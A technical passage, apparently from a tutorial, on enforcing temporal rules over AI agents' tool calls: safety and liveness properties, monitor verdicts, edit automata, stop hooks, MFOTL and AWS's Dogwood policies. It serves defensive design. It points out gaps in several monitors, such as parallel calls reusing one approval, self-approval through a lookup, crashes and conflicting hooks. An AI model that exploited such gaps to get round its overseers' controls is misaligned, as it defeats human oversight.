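The run so far doesn't satisfy $\rho$, but the agent hasn't broken the rule, because it can still run the tests. By contrast, once the agent deploys without testing, nothing it does afterwards can make the run comply with "run tests before deploying". A monitor can prevent that violation by refusing the deploy call. It can't prevent a violation of $\rho$ this way, because the agent breaks $\rho$ by omitting an action, which leaves no call to refuse.

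### Bad prefixes, safety and liveness

A *bad prefix* of a rule is a partial run that no continuation can repair. Formally, a finite trace $u$ is a bad prefix of $\varphi$ if $uv \not\models \varphi$ for every continuation $v$, including the empty one. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, used this idea to define two classes of rule:

- A *safety property* is a rule for which every violating trace has a bad prefix.
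- A *liveness property* is a rule with no bad prefixes, so every partial run has some continuation that satisfies it.

They wrote for programs that may run forever, and treated a program that stops as repeating its final state endlessly. The versions above are for finite traces, which suit agents better.

"Run tests before deploying" is a safety property. Any trace that violates it contains a deploy with no passing test before it. Later events can't change what came before that deploy, so the trace up to and including the deploy is a bad prefix. The same argument applies to every rule of the form $\mathsf{G}\,\psi$ where $\psi$ contains only past operators, including the stricter test rule and both readings of "never push after a failed build".

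The rule $\rho$, "every edit is eventually tested", is a liveness property. Appending a passing test to any trace produces a longer trace that satisfies $\rho$, because the test comes after every edit.

This proof treats every sequence of events as possible. A real agent may be unable to fix the code, and then the test never passes. The definition of liveness does not account for such limits.

Some rules belong to neither class. The formula $\neg\mathit{deploy}\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ forbids deploying before a test passes and also requires that a test pass at some point. It combines the safety property $\neg\mathit{deploy}\,\mathsf{W}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ with the liveness property $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule splits in this way. On finite traces, the argument is short. Let $P$ be the set of traces that satisfy the rule, and $B$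 the set of traces that have a bad prefix. Then:

$$P = \overline{B} \,\cap\, (P \cup B)$$

The equation holds because no trace in $P$ has a bad prefix. $\overline{B}$, the set of traces without a bad prefix, is a safety property, since a trace that has a bad prefix keeps it however it continues. $P \cup B$ is a liveness property, because any trace either has a bad prefix, and so is in $B$, or can be continued to a trace in $P$.

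A limit on the number of steps turns a duty into a safety property. For example, if a passing test must follow every edit within ten events, an edit followed by ten events without a passing test is a bad prefix.

### Verdicts before the run is over

A monitor that can answer only "satisfied" or "violated" will mislead its users during a run. When an edit has been made but the test has not yet run, "violated" is premature under $\rho$, and "satisfied" hides the missing test. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) therefore uses three verdicts. The verdict on the trace so far is *true* if every continuation satisfies the rule, *false* if none does, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

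These verdicts are never premature, but they say very little about $\rho$, which stays inconclusive at every point of every run. The same researchers refined the scheme in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* They split "inconclusive" according to what the answer would be if the run ended now. The verdict is *possibly true* if the trace so far would satisfy the rule, and *possibly false* if it would not. Here are the verdicts on the trace *edit, test_pass, edit, deploy*, with the stricter test rule (no edit since the last passing test) for comparison:

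| Event | $\rho$, three verdicts | $\rho$, four verdicts | Stricter test rule, four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit | inconclusive | possibly false | possibly true |
| test_pass | inconclusive | possibly true | possibly true |
| edit | inconclusive | possibly false | possibly true |
| deploy | inconclusive | possibly false | false |

If the run ends after the deploy, "possibly false" becomes a violation of $\rho$. AgentLTL and ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, both leave undecided rules open until the run ends.

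A rule's finite automaton is enough to compute the four verdicts. The verdict is "false" in a rejecting state from which no accepting state is reachable, and "true" in an accepting state from which no rejecting state is reachable. In any other state, it is "possibly true" if the state accepts and "possibly false" if it rejects. The VIOLATED state of the stricter test rule therefore means "false". In the automaton for $\rho$, each of the two states is reachable from the other, so the verdict is never final. A program can label every state with its verdict before the agent starts, so the monitor only has to look up the current state's label.

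Monitoring each rule separately can miss a violation of several rules together. Suppose the owners also forbid tests after a deploy, perhaps because the tests would write to the live database. After *edit, deploy*, no continuation satisfies both rules, since the edit still needs a test that the agent may no longer run. But the monitor for $\rho$ reports only "possibly false", and the monitor for the new rule reports "possibly true". A single monitor for both rules, joined by "and", reports "false" immediately. This problem can't arise with two safety properties, because any trace that breaks the combination has already permanently broken one of them.

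### Rules that never receive a final verdict

Bauer and colleagues call a partial run *ugly* if no continuation can lead to the verdict "true" or "false". A rule is *monitorable* if it has no ugly partial runs. By this definition, $\rho$ is not monitorable. After any partial run, one more passing test would satisfy the rule and one more edit would leave it unsatisfied, so even the empty run is ugly.

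Such rules are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from the collection behind Dwyer's pattern catalogue. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always reported "inconclusive". (The paper gives 44 elsewhere, but it counts 54 formulas as monitorable, which leaves 43.) This is consistent with Dwyer's survey, where "response", the pattern of $\rho$, was the most common pattern.

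The word "monitorable" promises less than it may seem to. The rule $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{notify}$, which requires the agent to notify the team at least once, is monitorable because a notification settles it as true. But no monitor can report a violation of it before the run ends. Bauer and colleagues also show that some monitorable rules can be settled either way without being safety properties. Their example, with an agent's events filled in, is:

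$$((\mathit{read} \vee \mathit{edit})\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{approve}) \vee \mathsf{G}\,\mathit{read}$$

An agent under this rule may read files indefinitely. If it edits anything, it needs approval at some point, and until then it may only read and edit. A deploy before approval makes the verdict "false", and an approval before any forbidden step makes it "true". An agent that edits and then stops without approval has broken the rule, but its run has no bad prefix. For preventing violations, it is therefore more useful to know whether a rule is a safety property than whether it is monitorable.

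### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. He derived three conditions that any rule must meet for such a monitor to enforce it:

1. The rule judges each run by itself, because the monitor observes only one run.
2. If a partial run is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it. The monitor can't know whether the program will continue, so it has to stop an unacceptable partial run immediately.
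3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to act at some particular step.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt a run enforces nothing else.

The first condition excludes some rules people might well set for agents. Checking the rule "The refund decision must not depend on the customer's nationality" requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done for another customer, and a single trace doesn't contain that information. Schneider's example of an excluded rule concerns the flow of information from one variable to another.

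$\rho$ fails the second condition. If the monitor allows the first edit, the run may end there with the edit untested. If the monitor halts the agent at the edit, it also prevents the acceptable run *edit, test_pass*.

The monitor could still guarantee $\rho$ by enforcing a stricter rule. For example, if it banned all file edits, the agent could never leave an edit untested. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stronger rule always enforces the weaker one too, but also forbids acceptable runs. A ban on edits is clearly too restrictive for a coding agent.

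A milder restriction is possible, in which the monitor refuses every call except *test* after an edit. Schneider gives a similar example, where a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but can't make the seller provide it. Likewise, the agent would have little else to do but test, though it could still give up. The restriction would also stop the agent from changing two files before testing them together, which is often the only sensible order.

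Most agent hooks deny a single call and let the agent try something else. Schneider considered this variant and found that a monitor that notifies the program instead of halting it can't enforce any additional rules.

### Holding back actions and adding new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. It can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions of its own. Ligatti and colleagues require it to produce a run that obeys the rule (*soundness*) and to leave a run unchanged if it already obeys the rule (*transparency*).

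The extra power comes mainly from delay. The monitor holds back actions while pretending to the program that they succeeded, and releases them once the whole sequence is acceptable. For $\rho$, this would work as follows:

1. The agent edits a file. The monitor holds the edit back and reports success.
2. The agent edits a second file, and the monitor holds that edit back too.
3. A test passes. The monitor releases both edits and the test, in their original order.
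4. If the run ends before a test passes, the held edits never take effect.

Every partial run that takes effect satisfies $\rho$, even though $\rho$ is a liveness property.

On infinite runs, this method works only for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, rules under which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. $\rho$ is a renewal property because each passing test clears all earlier edits. A rule that requires a separate test for each file is not. In a run that begins *edit a, edit b, test a, edit c, test b, edit d, test c* and continues in the same way, every edit gets its test, but some edit is always waiting, so the monitor never releases anything. If all runs end, every rule is a renewal property, so an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can check on finite traces and that the empty run satisfies.

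These theorems assume that the monitor can hold back an action while making it appear to the agent that the action has happened. Whether that is possible depends on the action. In step 3, the tests have to run on the edited files, but if the edits exist only in the monitor's queue, the tests run on the old code. The held edits must therefore take effect somewhere, such as in a private copy of the project. Suppression makes sense for file edits because version control already provides such a copy. The agent edits and tests on a separate branch, and the changes enter the shared code only after the tests pass.

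Holding an action back while reporting it as done makes much less sense when the action reaches other people or systems. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't falsely report that an email was sent, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. Delay can also change what an action does, as when a flight's price rises before the monitor releases the booking. Language models add a further risk because they plan their next steps from the responses they receive. If the monitor reports a queued email as sent, the agent may tell its user that it was sent.

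A monitor can often insert the missing action itself. If the agent requests a deploy with untested edits, the monitor can run the project's tests, then allow the deploy if they pass and refuse it if they fail. This needs a fixed test command that is safe to repeat. Coding agents already support something similar. Armadillo's *claude code hooks*, a third-party guide to Claude Code, includes a hook that starts a second agent to run the test suite before the first may stop. For a single fixed command, an ordinary script would be more predictable than a second agent.

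The monitor can insert the test run, but it can't make the tests pass. Other missing actions need judgement or another person. A monitor can't write a sensible citation into the agent's report after a web search, and it can ask for a manager's approval but can't give it. Ligatti and colleagues also mention actions that need secret keys the monitor doesn't have.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

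Not every safety property can be enforced. "The build must never fail" is a safety property, since any trace with a failed build is a bad prefix. But a monitor can detect the failure only after the build has run. It could refuse all builds, though that would also prevent the successful ones.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, make this precise by dividing events into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can't. They compare two rules with time limits, with a *tick* event for each unit of time:

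- After a *fail* event, no login may occur for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this rule. It can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. No monitor can enforce this by halting the system. The trace *request, tick, tick, tick* still complies, so the monitor has to accept it. The next tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't refuse a tick.

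Basin and colleagues strengthen the definition of safety to require that every violating trace have a bad prefix ending in an event the monitor can prevent. For rules that a finite automaton can express, a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable and, if it is, construct the monitor. Deciding enforceability is PSPACE-complete, so it can be slow for large rules.

For a coding agent, the division might look like this:

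| Event | Can the monitor prevent it? | Can the monitor cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| A push or deploy | yes, by refusing the call | yes, if it has the credentials |
| A test run | yes | yes |
| A passing test or a failed build | not once the tool is running | no |
| A user's approval | no | no, it can only ask |
| The passing of time | no | no |
| A notification to the team | yes | yes |

A monitor can enforce "Never push after a failed build" because only a push can break the rule, and the monitor can refuse any push that follows a failed build. It can't enforce "Tests must pass within ten minutes of an edit", which depends on the clock and the test results, because it controls neither. A team can often rewrite such a rule to restrict a call that the monitor can refuse, as in "No push unless tests have passed in the last ten minutes". Untested edits can then still sit in the agent's own copy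 for hours, but the rule keeps them out of the shared repository.

Deadlines become enforceable if the monitor can also cause the required event. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues) presents WhyEnf, an enforcer for conventional software that distinguishes between events it can cause, events it can suppress and events it can only observe. One of the paper's rules, from the European Union's data-protection law, requires a user's data to be deleted within 30 days of a request. WhyEnf can't prevent the request or delay the deadline, but it can cause the deletion. It can act before every clock tick, so it can order the deletion just before the deadline if the system hasn't already deleted the data.

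For this to work, the clock must not tick too fast. The interval $t$ between ticks has to satisfy

$$t > \delta_S + 2\delta_{S \leftrightarrow E} + \delta_E$$

where $\delta_S$ is the longest the system needs to report events and carry out the enforcer's commands, $\delta_{S \leftrightarrow E}$ is the longest communication time between the system and the enforcer, and $\delta_E$ is the longest the enforcer needs to decide. A 30-day limit leaves plenty of room.

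WhyEnf can enforce an "eventually" duty by causing the required event only if the duty has a finite deadline. Without one, there is no last moment at which the enforcer must act. In the coding example, this approach would suit "run the tests within an hour of each edit", because a monitor can start a test run. It would not suit "pass the tests within an hour", because a monitor can't make the tests pass. An enforcer could formally guarantee that rule by suppressing all edits, which would be sound but not transparent.

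### Refusing to let the agent finish

An agent's run usually ends because the model decides that it is done and returns a final answer instead of another tool call. If the surrounding program treats that decision as an event, *finish*, and lets a monitor refuse it, many duties without a deadline become enforceable as well. For $\rho$, the new rule is:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{finish} \to \neg(\neg\mathit{test\_pass}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{edit}))$$

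The part in the inner brackets is true if the agent has made an edit and no test has passed since. The whole formula has the form $\mathsf{G}\,\psi$ with only past operators in $\psi$, so it is a safety property, and the event that would break it is one the monitor can refuse. The same change works for any rule in LTLf: the monitor allows the agent to finish if the current verdict is "true" or "possibly true", and refuses if it is "possibly false" or "false". (A refusal on "false" can't repair the run, so the monitor should report that violation instead of sending the agent back to work.)

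Coding agents already offer this control through stop hooks. Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation lists *Stop* among the events that occur once per turn, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one user message. OpenAI likewise lists Codex's *Stop* event among those whose hooks run at the level of a turn. A hook on this event can return the decision "block" with a reason. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* that "block" here makes the agent continue working. The word is confusing because the same decision prevents an action when a hook returns it before a tool call.

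*Stop writing rules in AGENTS.md*, a guide by the software consultancy Evil Martians, gives a complete example. When Claude Code tries to stop, a hook runs code-style checks on the changed files. If a check fails, the hook exits with code 2 and the agent has to continue. The hook inspects the files instead of the trace, which is a good choice when the final files show whether the duty has been met. No file shows whether the agent notified the team after a deploy, so a hook for that duty has to read the trace.

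Evil Martians warn that if a hook refuses to let an unsupervised agent stop until it fixes an error it can't fix, the agent will loop endlessly and use up tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Their remedy uses a field called *stop_hook_active*, which is true when an earlier refusal has already made the agent continue. In that case, their script runs the checks again but lets the agent stop whatever the result. The rule then requires only that the agent get one more chance to make the checks pass.

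This compromise is hard to avoid when a rule requires a result the agent may be unable to produce. It is safer to insist that the agent *run* the tests, because a working agent can nearly always do that. If the rule requires the tests to *pass*, a team could refuse the agent's first few attempts to stop, then let it stop and record the run as a violation.

A turn is also shorter than a task. An agent that stops to ask "which database should I use?" ends its turn, and a hook that requires passing tests would prevent it from asking. The check can't wait until the session ends, because a hook on Claude Code's *SessionEnd* event can't affect the session, according to Implexa's *Complete Claude Code hooks reference*. A better stop hook would distinguish a question from a claim that the task is complete, which usually means interpreting the agent's last message.

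Other hooks can also interfere. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation, a hook that returns "continue": false overrides any decision to block, so one hook can end a run that another would keep going. Codex starts all matching hooks for an event at the same time, so a stop hook that looks for a passing test in the record can't rely on another stop hook to have run the tests first.

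### Why a crash still defeats the duty

This works only if the agent asks to finish. A run can also end because the machine loses power, the user closes the program, or the account runs out of money, and then the monitor has no request to refuse. The argument that Basin and colleagues use for clock ticks also applies here. After an edit, the monitor has to let the run continue, since a test may follow. If the run then crashes, it ends with an untested edit. It still satisfies the rule about *finish*, because the agent never finished, but it violates the original duty $\rho$.

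An exhausted budget is especially hard to handle because the model uses more tokens each time the monitor refuses to let the agent stop. An agent that can't make the tests pass may use up its budget on refused attempts to stop, and end with an untested edit anyway. Reserving part of the budget for a final test run guarantees that the tests run, but not that they pass.

A monitor on another machine may survive the crash. It can then run the tests, report the unmet duty or start a new agent to complete it. This recovery may come too late for urgent duties, such as closing a security hole that the agent opened temporarily.

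It is more reliable to require the agent to fulfil the duty before it takes the risky step. If edits stay on a separate branch until the tests pass, a crash leaves an abandoned branch but does not harm the shared code. Similarly, "after every deploy, notify the team" can become "no deploy before the team has been notified", a safety property that a monitor can enforce by refusing the deploy. If the agent crashes between the two steps, the team is told about a deploy that never happened, which is usually a much smaller problem than a deploy nobody knows about.

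## Rules about particular objects, time limits and running totals

Suppose an office agent can pay invoices, and its owners require a manager's approval before each payment. With the operators introduced so far, the rule is $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{pay} \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approve})$. The manager approves a payment of €200 to a printing firm called Acme, and the agent then makes three payments:

| Time | Event | If any earlier approval counts | If payee and amount must match |
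|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | manager approves €200 to Acme | | |
| 9:05 | agent pays €200 to Acme | allowed | allowed |
| 9:10 | agent pays €900 to Acme | allowed | refused |
| 9:15 | agent pays €200 to Zenith | allowed | refused |

The formula permits all three payments because *approve* is only true or false at each position, with no record of what the manager approved. To refuse the last two, a monitor has to compare the details of each payment with those of the earlier approval.

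### Variables for payees, amounts and commits

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can express this comparison. "First-order" means that formulas can contain variables for objects such as payees or files, and "metric" means that the temporal operators can have time limits. WhyEnf, the enforcer that can order the deletion of a user's data before a deadline, takes its rules in this logic. Events now have arguments: $\mathit{pay}(p,a)$ is a payment of amount $a$ to payee $p$. The rule becomes:

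$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall p\,\forall a\,(\mathit{pay}(p,a) \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approve}(p,a))$$

When the agent tries to pay €900 to Acme, $p$ is Acme and $a$ is 900, and the monitor looks for an earlier approval with exactly these values.

The owners have to decide which details must match, and how closely. An exact match on the amount would block a payment of €199.50 after a small discount. They could treat the approved amount as a maximum instead:

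$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall p\,\forall a\,(\mathit{pay}(p,a) \to \mathsf{O}\,\exists b\,(\mathit{approve}(p,b) \wedge a \le b))$$

Both versions let the agent pay Acme €200 ten times on one approval, so the owners may also want each approval to expire after one use. If large payments need two managers, the formula also needs variables $u$ and $v$ for the managers, with the condition $u \neq v$ so that one manager can't give both approvals.

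Variables also improve the test rule for the coding agent. Version control systems such as Git give every saved version of the code, called a commit, an identifier computed from its contents. The rule can therefore require a passing test of the same commit:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall v\,(\mathit{deploy}(v) \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{test\_pass}(v))$$

Any edit leads to a new commit with a new identifier, so an old test result no longer counts. The earlier version of this rule, with $\neg\mathit{edit}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$, works only if the monitor receives every edit. The new version needs only the tests and deploys, so it still works when edits happen on a developer's machine and never pass through a gateway. It assumes that the tests ran on exactly that commit, with no uncommitted changes.

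If the agent could pay only ten suppliers, the owners could write an ordinary rule for each one instead of using variables. Rules about future commits need variables because the owners can't write a separate rule for each commit before it exists.

### Time windows

An approval from last March probably shouldn't count today. In MFOTL, each position $i$ of the trace has a timestamp $\tau_i$, and timestamps never decrease. A window on "once" limits how far back the matching event may lie:

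$$w,i \models \mathsf{O}_{[l,u]}\,\varphi \iff \exists j \le i:\ l \le \tau_i - \tau_j \le u \ \text{ and }\ w,j \models \varphi$$

"Since" takes a window in the same way. In $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}_{[l,u]}\,\psi$, the window applies to the time that has passed since $\psi$. A rule that accepts approvals for one hour is:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall p\,\forall a\,(\mathit{pay}(p,a) \to \mathsf{O}_{[0,1\mathrm{h}]}\,\mathit{approve}(p,a))$$

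If the manager approves the payment at 9:00, the agent has until 10:00 to make it. A window can also start later than zero. The formula $\mathsf{O}_{[1\mathrm{d},7\mathrm{d}]}\,\mathit{approve}(p,a)$ requires an approval between one and seven days old, which gives people a day to change their minds.

### Running totals

A limit on each payment doesn't limit what the agent spends in a day, since it can make many small payments. To cap the total, the formula has to add up amounts. Basic MFOTL can't do this, but an extension adds aggregates such as sums and counts. If $k$ is a unique number for each payment, a limit of €5,000 in any 24 hours is:

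$$\mathsf{G}\,\Bigl(\sum_{(k,p,a)\,:\;\mathsf{O}_{[0,24\mathrm{h}]}\,\mathit{pay}(k,p,a)} a \ \le\ 5000\Bigr)$$

The sum covers all payments in the last 24 hours, including the one the agent is proposing. The number $k$ is needed because the monitor collects matching values in a *set*, which contains each element only once. Without $k$, two payments of €900 to Acme would be the same pair (Acme, 900), and the monitor would count €900 instead of €1,800.

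### What the monitor has to remember

The monitors in the earlier sections stored one bit for each past operator. With variables, the monitor stores a table of all the values for which the formula is true. For $\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approve}(p,a)$, let $A_i$ be the set of pairs that a manager approves at position $i$. The table $R_i$ then follows the same kind of equation as the single bit did:

$$R_i = A_i \cup R_{i-1}$$

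For "since", the monitor also deletes every row for which the left-hand condition has just failed.

No monitor design can avoid this growth. Suppose a rule lets the agent pay only approved payees, and there are $n$ possible payees. If two histories approve different sets of payees, some payee is approved in only one of them, and the monitor must allow a payment to that payee after that history and reject it after the other. The monitor must therefore be in a different state after each history. Since there are $2^n$ possible sets, it needs at least $2^n$ states, or $n$ bits of memory. If the number of payees has no limit, no finite automaton can check the rule.

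A window helps because the monitor can delete old rows. For the one-hour approval rule, it stores each approved pair with the time of its latest approval, and deletes the pair an hour after that time. If managers approve at most ten payments a minute, the table never has more than about 600 rows. Without the window, it could have more than five million after a year. Memory use is only guaranteed to stay small if the rate of events is also limited, because any number of events could otherwise arrive within one window.

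A sum is harder to monitor over a moving time window than over the whole run. The monitor can keep a whole-run total by storing only one number and adding each payment to it. To keep a moving 24-hour total, it must also subtract each payment a day later, so it has to store the amount and time of every payment in the last 24 hours.

Forgetting also affects permissions and bans differently. If an approval leaves the window, the agent has to ask again, which is slower but safe. With a 24-hour window, the rule "send no email outside the company after reading confidential data" stops applying a day after the agent reads the data, even if the confidential text is still in its context. A long-lasting ban therefore needs a record that is kept for a long time, though the record can often be small. A single bit is enough to store the fact that the agent has read confidential data.

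### Dogwood and its relation to Cedar

In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules of this kind. AWS uses it in AgentCore Policy, a service that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway. Dogwood extends Cedar, an earlier AWS language whose rules are stateless. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so customers can keep their existing rules and add history-dependent ones only where they need them.

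Both languages have *permit* rules, which allow certain calls, and *forbid* rules, which block certain calls. The engine allows a call only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, so it denies any call that no rule covers.

A Dogwood rule can include a *temporal* block with conditions on earlier events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event for each tool:

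| Event | When the engine records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| request | it authorizes a call | the call's inputs |
| response | the tool returns successfully | inputs and outputs |
| error | it denies a call, or the tool returns an error | inputs |

Rule writers have to choose carefully between these events. Suppose a deploy requires an earlier event from the test tool. If the rule matches a *request*, the agent can deploy as soon as it has started the tests. If the rule matches any *response*, the agent has to wait for the test tool to finish, but it can deploy even if tests failed. To require passing tests, the rule has to match a response whose output field shows that they passed.

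The *error* event occurs both when the engine denies an action and when an allowed action fails for a technical reason. One of AWS's sample policies uses this event to block transfers for three minutes after a denied balance lookup, so it also blocks them after an allowed lookup that fails.

Four operators cover most needs, and each corresponds to something in MFOTL:

| Dogwood | Meaning | In MFOTL |
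|---|---|---|
| `formerly within 1h` E | E occurred in the last hour | $\mathsf{O}_{[0,1\mathrm{h}]}\,E$ |
| `!D since within 1h` E | E occurred in the last hour, and D has not occurred since | $\neg D\,\mathsf{S}_{[0,1\mathrm{h}]}\,E$ |
| `count` | number of matching events in the window | count aggregate |
| `sum` | total of an input field over those events | sum aggregate |

According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, AWS defined Dogwood's common operators on top of a core subset of MFOTL.

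InfoQ also describes how Dogwood and Cedar work together. Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field of the *context*, the extra information that Cedar receives with a request. When a call arrives, the Dogwood interpreter evaluates the condition on the event history and writes the result into the field. Cedar then makes its decision. For a rule that permits a transfer only after a lookup, Cedar would in effect evaluate something like this (the field name is made up):

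```
permit (principal, action == Transfer, resource)
when { context.account_was_looked_up };
```

Cedar itself stays stateless, so the same request with the same context always gets the same answer. The component that fills in the field holds all the memory. AWS still made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's automated analysis isn't available for rules with temporal conditions.

### A transfer only to an account the agent has looked up

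Language models sometimes invent details such as account numbers. AWS documents a policy that stops an agent from sending money to an invented account. With shortened tool names, it is:

```
permit (principal, action == Transfer, resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Lookup::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
  }
};
```

*Lookup* takes a customer's identifier and returns that customer's account number and balance. The last line of the condition serves the same purpose as the variable $p$ by requiring the account number in the earlier output to equal the destination of the proposed transfer. The line above it limits the match to events on the same gateway. A second policy permits all lookups, because otherwise the engine would deny them and no lookup response would enter the history.

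Here is how the engine decides a series of calls, with invented accounts and times:

| Time | Call | Matching lookup in the last hour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | transfer to account 17 | none | deny |
| 10:01 | look up customer Lee, which returns account 17 | not required | allow |
| 10:02 | transfer to account 17 | 10:01 | allow |
| 10:03 | transfer to account 40 | none | deny |
| 11:30 | transfer to account 17 | none, the lookup is too old | deny |

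The policy guarantees that the account number came from the lookup tool, but not that the account belongs to the right person. If the agent looks up the wrong one of two customers called Lee, the transfer still goes through. The policy also doesn't restrict the amount.

Another AWS example is closer to the approval rule at the start of this section. It permits a sale of shares only if, in the previous hour, an approval tool returned a positive answer for the same stock and number of shares.

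### An approval that works once

To make each approval good for one transfer, AWS uses "since":

```
permit (principal, action == Transfer, resource)
when temporal {
  !Transfer::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 1h
  Lookup::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

The lookup stands in for an approval here because AWS's example has only three tools. (In practice this would be a poor choice, since the agent could approve its own transfers by making another lookup. The approval has to come from an event that the agent can't produce alone.) The condition is true if a lookup has succeeded in the last hour and no transfer has succeeded since:

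| Step | Call | Condition before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | transfer | false, no approval yet | deny |
| 2 | lookup (the approval) | not required | allow |
| 3 | transfer | true | allow |
| 4 | transfer | false, step 3 used the approval | deny |
| 5 | lookup (a new approval) | not required | allow |
| 6 | transfer | true | allow |

This is the same pattern as the earlier rule that every deploy needs its own test run, $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{deploy} \to \mathsf{Y}(\neg\mathit{deploy}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{test\_pass}))$. That formula needs $\mathsf{Y}$ so that the check starts at the step before the current deploy. Dogwood excludes the proposed transfer by matching responses, because that transfer has no response yet. For the same reason, two transfers that the agent sends in parallel can both use one approval.

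A transfer that ends in an error doesn't use up the approval, so the agent can try again. But if the bank carries out the transfer and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, the engine records an error and the agent may pay twice.

If both policies are installed, each can allow transfers that the other is meant to prevent, because the engine needs only one permit rule to apply. After a lookup of account 17 and a transfer to it, the one-time policy no longer permits a second transfer to account 17, but the looked-up-account policy still does. After a new lookup of account 17, the looked-up-account policy doesn't permit a transfer to account 40, but the one-time policy does.

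Joining the two conditions with "and" in a single permit rule is better, but still not quite right. The agent could look up account 17, pay it, look up account 40, and then pay account 17 again, because the second lookup counts as a fresh approval for any account. The account has to appear on both sides of "since":

```
!Transfer::response{ eventResource: resource,
    input.toAccount: context.input.toAccount }
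since within 1h
Lookup::response{ eventResource: resource,
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount }
```

In MFOTL, this is $\neg\mathit{paid}(p)\,\mathsf{S}_{[0,1\mathrm{h}]}\,\mathit{looked\_up}(p)$. Each lookup now allows one transfer to the account it returned, and transfers to other accounts don't affect it.

### Rules in which a call can match itself

A cool-down rule makes the agent wait between two uses of the same tool. AWS's version forbids a transfer if another transfer has succeeded in the last minute:

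```
forbid (principal, action == Transfer, resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1m Transfer::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

If the rule uses `request` instead of `response`, the agent can never make a transfer. When a condition refers to the same tool as the proposed call, the engine includes that call's own request event in the history it searches. The one-minute window extends to the present, so every proposed transfer would match its own request, and the rule would forbid it. With `response`, the proposed call can't match itself because the tool hasn't run yet.

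Limits on counts and totals do match requests, so the proposed call counts towards the limit. One of AWS's sample policies forbids a transfer if there have been more than three transfer requests in the last five minutes, including the proposed one, so the engine denies the fourth. The policy counts distinct positions in the history, so two identical transfers count as two, just as the formula for the daily total counts payments with different values of $k$ separately.

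AWS's sample budget forbids a transfer when the five-minute total is at least 3,000. With transfers of 1,000 each, the engine allows two and denies the third, which would bring the total to exactly 3,000. To let the agent transfer the full 3,000, owners have to write `>` instead of `>=`.

The count doesn't show whether different people acted. AWS notes that two matching events satisfy a threshold of two approvals, even if both come from the same caller. InfoQ lists an operator for counting distinct values, *count_distinct_within*, in the open-source language, but the examples in AWS's guide for the service don't include it.

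Forbid rules also need an accompanying permit rule, because the engine denies everything by default. AWS recommends pairing its call limit and budget with a permit for transfers. If the engine also contains the looked-up-account policy, an unconditional permit would make that policy useless by allowing transfers to any account.

### Limits of the service

According to AWS's August 2026 documentation, AgentCore Policy has quotas of 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy, and a maximum window of 24 hours.

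The first limit is high enough for a single workflow. AWS enforces a chain of steps with one policy per link, so a fixed sequence of ten calls takes nine temporal policies. A company with hundreds of written procedures would need to spread them over several engines or choose the most important ones. The limit on operators affects rules with many prerequisites. If a transfer requires four earlier checks, one permit rule can't hold a "formerly" for each. The owners could instead write four forbid rules, each blocking the transfer if a different check is missing.

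The 24-hour window is probably the most restrictive limit. If a manager approves a payment on Friday afternoon, the agent can't use that approval on Monday. Policies also can't enforce a monthly budget, and any ban that depends on an earlier event ends within a day. For approvals, the company can work around the limit by storing them in a database and giving the agent a tool to look them up. On Monday, the agent calls this tool, and a temporal policy permits the payment if the tool has just returned "approved" for the same payee and amount. Only the lookup then has to fall within the 24-hour window.

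Some limit is understandable, because the engine has to keep events for as long as a rule may need them. InfoQ reports that evaluation time can depend on the length of the event log. The log also contains sensitive data, since a monitor has to store account numbers in some form to compare them. Anyone who runs Dogwood independently therefore needs durable storage and a policy on how long to keep the records.

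### Changes since the August release

Dogwood's open-source release included a reference interpreter, a program that evaluates Dogwood policies. InfoQ reports that AWS offered it for exploring and testing the language, not for authorization in production. Customers could use AgentCore Policy to enforce Dogwood rules on real systems.

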